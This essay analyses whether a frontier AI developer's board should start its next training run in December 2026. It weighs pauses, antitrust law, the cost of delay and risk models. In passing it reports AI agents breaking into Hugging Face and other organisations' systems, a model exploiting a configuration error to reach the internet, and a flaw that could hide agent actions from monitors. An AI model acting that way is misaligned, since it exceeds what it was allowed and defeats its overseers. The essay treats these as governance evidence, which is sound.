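Police and insurers have counted human crashes for decades, so the regulator can ask whether a driverless car is better than a human driver. Nobody has a comparable record of how often superintelligent systems escape control, and developers' estimates differ widely. Injury crashes are common enough for a company to measure an improvement within months, but nobody can measure the frequency of a one-time catastrophe before it happens.

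A driverless car can kill only a few people in one crash. A fault shared across the fleet could kill more, but the company can take the cars off the road. California reversed part of its policy within a week of the November incidents, although that would not have undone any deaths. A government could withdraw permission to use an AI model just as quickly, but that wouldn't recover stolen copies. RAND's argument that early use speeds improvement applies to AI only if people survive the early mistakes and can still correct them.

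## A worked decision on starting the next frontier training run

In early December 2026, the board of a frontier developer must decide whether to start pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. Engineers then make the model a capable agent through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for completing tasks.

The board believes that nobody should train such a model yet. It could start on schedule, delay for a few weeks, pause and resume if nobody follows, stop for good, or start while lobbying for laws that bind every developer. It can look at what happened over the previous four months when developers slowed down, but it has nothing like the crash record that a road-safety regulator can use.

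### The record from August to November 2026

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had also broken into other organisations' systems, stopped some training over the summer too. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old job. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) gives these details and adds that neither company was stopping altogether.

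On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thought AI was now speeding up AI research so much that capabilities might grow faster than people's ability to control them. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. He called for outside evaluators with employee-level access inside each company, common limits among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

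Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the proposal and backed access for independent evaluators, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. Anthropic agreed to an assessment by METR in October, and OpenAI brought in its four outside organisations in November. Amodei says the voluntary accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House in September recommends similar steps.

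On 20 September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the safety groups METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitors. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the patches. In late September OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's unauthorised behaviour.

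Other releases went ahead. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), reposted on the partisan site Freedom Bunker.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November. The company wanted at least six more weeks to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and it would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by then. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse. For 14 days after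 training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making future models more capable, though safety research was exempt. Smaller research projects continued, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* the same day. They defend OpenAI's proposed capability limits as a way to control how far superintelligence exceeds human intelligence, and they want the limits to rise as safety methods and people's abilities improve. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal gives governments no particular role. Amodei, by contrast, wants a law that would let public agencies or licensed testers block a training run.

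### What rivals did after each pause

| What one company held back | What rivals did | What this shows about cause |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, some reinforcement learning, August | Anthropic disclosed a partial pause of its own | Little, because both companies were reacting to break-ins by their own models |
| Anthropic, some training, over the summer | OpenAI restarted its largest planned run | Nothing, because OpenAI restarted before Anthropic's announcement |
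| OpenAI, training of its most capable models, 20 September to 1 October | Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September | Little, because Anthropic must have prepared the release earlier |
| OpenAI, the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, from late September | Google released four models and Anthropic two | Rivals didn't hold back their own releases, but they may not have sped up either |
| Anthropic, pretraining, November to January | OpenAI proposed shared limits but no halt | It is too early to tell |

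No rival clearly stopped in any of these cases because another company had. But the five cases barely tested whether rivals would follow a pause, because no company asked the others to join or announced what would count as joining, and most of the pauses ended within weeks. If the board still treated them as independent trials, Laplace's rule for estimating chances from a few cases, which adds one success and one failure to the record, would put the probability of being followed next time at one in seven.

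A rival could also follow without anyone noticing. Companies don't usually announce when they start pretraining, and Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. OpenAI similarly complains that without shared standards, a developer that slows down can't tell whether others are doing the same, which is Rawls's problem of assurance.

Embedded evaluators spread much faster. Altman supported the idea within days and cited Amodei, which is better evidence of influence than timing alone. But OpenAI was already working with METR on the Hugging Face incident, and evaluators cost a developer far less than a training run. So the record suggests that one company can persuade another to copy a cheap precaution. It gives little reason to expect rivals to copy an expensive one, though it doesn't rule that out.

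### Checking the five options

A company can lobby whether or not it trains, so the board should add lobbying to each of the other options. "Continue while lobbying" is a separate option only if continuing to train gives the company more influence on legislators. Its executives will say that it does, because governments listen to companies at the frontier. A critic can answer that legislators may find a company more convincing when it has already given something up.

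A law became more likely in November. American legislation has stalled under Republicans, but Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that they could push a bill through despite a likely cool response from the White House. A run that starts in December can't benefit from a law that passes in the spring, which is a reason to wait, though a bill might take years.

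Some directors will say that the company can't afford to wait. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, so a company in its position can't claim that a few months' delay is impossible. A lasting stop is also possible, although the current board can't guarantee that later boards will keep to it. The conditional pause is the hardest option to check, because the company would have to talk to its competitors.

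### The antitrust obstacle

America's main competition law, the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are especially suspicious of agreements to produce less, and developers who agree to delay their next models are temporarily agreeing to produce less. They would argue that the delay was for safety, but this defence has failed before. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices led to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence and held that arguments against competition itself should be made to Congress.

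In September Amodei called some forms of coordination "legally challenging" and said they needed government support. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that Altman replied two days later that OpenAI didn't need an exemption or a new law to start earning the public's confidence. He mentioned outside auditors and the written safety cases that OpenAI now prepares before major reinforcement learning runs.

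A company can take those steps, or delay its own model, without any agreement with its competitors. Competitors may also lobby together for a law that would slow them all, and the Supreme Court has protected such joint lobbying since 1961. It is riskier for a developer to announce that it will stay paused as long as its rivals pause too, because regulators could treat the announcement as an invitation to collude.

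The board could lower this risk by tying its decision to resume to something other than its rivals' agreement, such as whether Congress passes a law or outside assessors judge the industry's security to be adequate. It could also describe its plan to the Justice Department, which will say in advance whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. The department might say no or take months to answer, but a company that cites competition law as its reason for not pausing should at least be able to show that it asked.

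### Who faces the danger, and what they get for it

Starting the run would expose billions of people to a danger they haven't accepted, though it wouldn't treat them as a mere resource, since the plan doesn't need anyone to come to harm. The company can answer that the same people stand to benefit, and that it can control how large the danger is. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that careful developers can make the risks very small, so he rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He also thinks these developers' systems will be among the best defences against badly built ones.

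In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that careless developers make things worse and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. He objects that Amodei asserts more than he argues that good practice will be enough for the systems that come next.

Under Hansson's test, the company may count only the benefits that the new model would add to those of today's models. It should also assess the danger of each stage separately. During pretraining, the main danger is theft of the model, and the danger of losing control grows once agents built on it start doing research inside the company. Amodei wants the law to require one risk assessment when training starts and another before internal use. The board could adopt this approach now by approving only pretraining.

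A company that had spent billions of dollars on a model probably wouldn't leave it unused if the decision were the company's alone. But this step depends on whether outsiders can show that the danger is small enough for the people exposed to it to gain on balance. They haven't shown this yet, so for now the run infringes people's rights and needs a strong justification.

### The cost of delay

Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If he is right, some people will die because progress was slower than it could have been, and their deaths matter as much as deaths from an AI accident.

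Nick Bostrom makes the most far-reaching version of this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, because everyone now alive will die without it. In his simplest calculation, people have about 40 years left on average, and would have about 1,400 if superintelligence kept them as healthy as twenty-year-olds. Building it would then lengthen the average life unless the chance that it would kill everyone was above 97%.

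This calculation compares building superintelligence with never building it, but the board is choosing when to take the next step. On many assumptions, the best course in Bostrom's fuller models of timing is to move quickly to a very capable system and then pause briefly before using it fully. He warns that badly run pauses could do more harm than good.

A rough calculation shows how much a delay must improve safety to be worthwhile. It assumes, very generously, that superintelligence would prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths each year from the day it arrived. Someone who dies just before that day loses about as much as a similar person whom the system kills, so the board can compare deaths from delay directly with deaths from extinction. The last column gives the reduction in extinction risk that would be expected to save as many of the 8 billion people now alive as would die because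 of the delay.

| Delay to the whole industry | Deaths it would fail to prevent | Reduction in extinction risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 7 million | 0.09 percentage points |
| One year | 60 million | 0.75 percentage points |
| Two years | 120 million | 1.5 percentage points |
| Twenty years | 1.2 billion | 15 percentage points |

In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. If it would reduce that risk by more than 1.5 percentage points, a two-year delay would be worthwhile even on these generous assumptions. A twenty-year delay would be much harder to justify to people now alive. Those who also care about future generations would accept a longer delay, since extinction would prevent those generations from existing.

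A delay by one company leads to fewer deaths, because a rival may produce the cures anyway. If the company has a 40% chance of being first, its six-week delay leads to at most about 2.8 million expected deaths. Medical researchers can also keep using its existing models in the meantime.

Opponents of pausing add that a pause might never end. If a one-year pause has a 10% chance of lasting thirty years instead, its expected length is 3.9 years, and to be worthwhile it has to reduce the risk by about 2.9 percentage points instead of 0.75. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders do have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). But OpenAI's September pause ended after 11 days, and investors would press any company to resume. The worry about permanence is therefore a poor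 reason for one company not to delay, though it is a good reason to think carefully about how a law would end a pause.

Under the worse-off principle, the losses of shareholders and customers drop out of the comparison, but patients who would die waiting count in full.

### When restraint is dangerous

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, argues for the ability to slow down. Making each new level of AI safe takes time, and competition may not allow enough of it. He says that if people admit this could happen but would refuse to slow down even then, their plan for that situation is "to die". He therefore wants to start "building the brakes" by creating the ability to restrain development before anyone knows whether the world will need it.

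Carlsmith is much less confident about using them. An international body able to stop every developer would hold great power, and governments might merge the competing projects into one. Restraint could also let authoritarian states take the lead. If people saw it as clumsy or unnecessary, they might turn against safety measures altogether. If unused progress built up during a pause, society might later have to adapt to all of it at once.

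He also explains why a worldwide pause could weaken over time. Inspectors can track the chips that frontier training needs, because few companies make them, but better algorithms are hard to detect. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed to train a given model every year, then after a little over four years someone who hid 5% of the chips could train a model that had once needed all of them. Approving new models safely is harder than stopping everyone, because countries might have to show each other their algorithms.

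Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, makes a similar criticism of Amodei's proposed law. According to Freedom Bunker, he objects that Amodei discusses how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could switch it off, and that the rules would favour companies with large legal teams. But Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for the harm they cause, so his regulator wouldn't be the only check on companies.

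Most of these worries concern governments and treaties, so they affect what the company should lobby for more than whether it should delay a run. The worry about authoritarian states applies to both. Amodei estimates that American developers are at most 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If all the American developers delayed by six weeks, they would lose between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. Amodei says a delay of a year or two would help, but that could use up the whole lead unless China also slowed down or export controls on chips held it back. His argument for more time therefore depends on one of those happening.

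Carlsmith's case for building the capacity to slow or stop AI development is strong even for someone who never expects to use it. A developer can fund research on detecting secret training runs, or support rules for tracking chips, without deciding that anyone should stop this year.

### Whether the company's rivals would be worse

Amodei calls his strategy a "Race to the Top". When candidates accept jobs at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become more interested in the practice. He says the phrase doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He admits that the strategy works better for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

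Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is therefore running two races, one to superintelligence and one to good practice, and drawing its rivals into both. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers Anthropic's idea of good practice far from adequate. He also notes that a company can influence others from second place, and Amodei partly agrees. If influence is what matters, a delay that shortens the company's lead by six weeks does much less damage than it would if safety depended on finishing first.

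The company also has to show that it is safer. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins in 2026 by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. Anthropic found its own after reviewing 141,000 test runs, while Google disclosed three after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal. This suggests Anthropic was more forthcoming, but not that Anthropic's models were under better control. Fortune (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI gave similar accounts of what had gone wrong.

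In the small model of the race, the total risk is 16% if everyone continues. Suppose a six-week delay lowers the careful developer's chance of being first from 40% to 37%. Even if no other developer delays, the total risk falls if the careful developer uses the time to cut its own risk from 10% to below about 9.2%. If its chance of being first falls to 30% instead, it has to cut its own risk to below 6.7%.

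Anthropic says the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. There was clearly work to do, but the number doesn't show how many of the issues were serious. METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A developer that delays for six weeks now gives up about as much progress as it would have in twelve weeks then, so the need for delay and the progress lost to it are both increasing.

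The model can also compare a conditional pause with training when the company lobbies for a binding law in both cases. Suppose the law would lower the risk to 5%, and there is a 15% chance that others would follow a pause if no law passes. If lobbying has a 30% chance of success either way, the risk is 12.1% with a pause and 12.7% with training. If pausing reduces the company's influence, so that its lobbying has only a 20% chance of success, the risk with a pause rises to 13.2%. The choice therefore depends on whether legislators would take the company less seriously after it paused.

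In this model, a lasting stop does worse than a conditional pause unless it is much more likely to make others follow. If a conditional pause has a 15% chance of making others follow, a lasting stop would need a 32% chance to be equally safe. Supporters of a lasting stop could argue that rivals would take a permanent sacrifice more seriously, but there is no direct evidence because no leading developer has tried it.

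### What the board may do

A short delay that makes the model safer is close to required. The company loses money and part of its lead, and some patients might wait longer for a cure, but those patients have no right to have the company endanger others on their behalf. The exception is a delay that would let a much more dangerous rival get ahead. A board relying on that exception should name the rival and explain why a few weeks would make the difference.

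However, the duty to delay is conditional. If the company is going to train the model, it ought to make the model safer first, but that doesn't mean it may start in January. The trolley cases suggested that lowering the total risk may not be enough to justify the run. The company would also first have to show that its rivals would go ahead, that they are more dangerous, and that its own run would reduce the danger. The evidence from 2026 supports the first claim better than the other two.

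If the board thinks its rivals have even a one in ten chance of following, the case for a conditional pause is stronger than the case for a private delay. Rivals could respond to a conditional pause, and the company would learn something even if they didn't. The obstacles are competition law and the danger that the company would resume in a hurry. An employee or a regulator may reach a different conclusion, since neither is deciding whether to start the run.

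### A company judging its own case

Every estimate in this decision comes partly from the company, which earns more if it concludes that its rivals are reckless, that its own safeguards work and that influence requires being ahead. Those conclusions favor speed, but a company can also profit from looking cautious. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches acknowledges that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the announcement.

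The same critic found that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" as a risk to investors in the documents for its share listing on 26 October. He believes Anthropic did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. His stronger objection is that Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough to start.

The board could answer this by publishing the conditions for starting now and letting the embedded evaluators say whether the company has met them. The evaluators would need to be free to publish a negative verdict.

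Outsiders should also be able to check the waiting period. If a developer produced a new frontier model every 120 days and relied on each one to build the next, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 12%. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would lengthen it by 50 to 75%. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could use the previous model while they waited. Anthropic calls its shorter period an experiment and may extend it. If it believes every developer should wait 60 days, it ought to explain why 14 is enough for itself. Competition from rivals that don't wait is a reasonable explanation only if Anthropic would wait longer once those rivals waited too.

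### Which options survive

The table compares three views. On the strict rights view, a company may not expose people to grave danger without their consent or a fair return, whatever its rivals do. The worse-off view applies Regan's two principles to outcomes, so more deaths are worse than fewer, and lesser losses carry no weight against deaths. It permits training only if rivals would endanger the same people anyway. On the expected-harm view, a company should add up every harm and benefit and choose the option with the best total. The percentages come from the small model, which uses invented numbers.

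| Option | Strict rights view | Worse-off view | Expected-harm view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue on schedule | Ruled out, unless outsiders can show that the danger is small and that those exposed get a fair return | Survives if rivals would go ahead anyway and waiting would lead to more deaths | Survives if a delay would do little for safety and rivals have less than an 8% chance of following a pause |
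| Short delay | The delay survives; the later run survives only if the danger has become small | Survives if it prevents more deaths among the public than it causes among waiting patients, and rivals would go ahead anyway | Survives if the safety gained outweighs the lead lost, for example if the company's own risk falls from 10% to below 9.2% |
| Conditional pause | The pause survives; the plan to resume if nobody follows does not | Survives if others might follow, and resuming would leave fewer people dead than staying out | Survives if the chance that others follow is above 8%, or above 19% if the company would resume in a hurry |
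| Lasting unilateral stop | Survives whatever rivals do | Survives if others would follow, or if the company is no safer than its rivals | Survives if it is much more likely than a conditional pause to make others follow, or if the company is no safer than its rivals |
| Continue while lobbying for binding limits | The lobbying survives; the training does not | Survives if rivals would go ahead anyway and the company could not lobby as well while paused | Survives if pausing would cost more in influence over the law than it would gain by making others follow |
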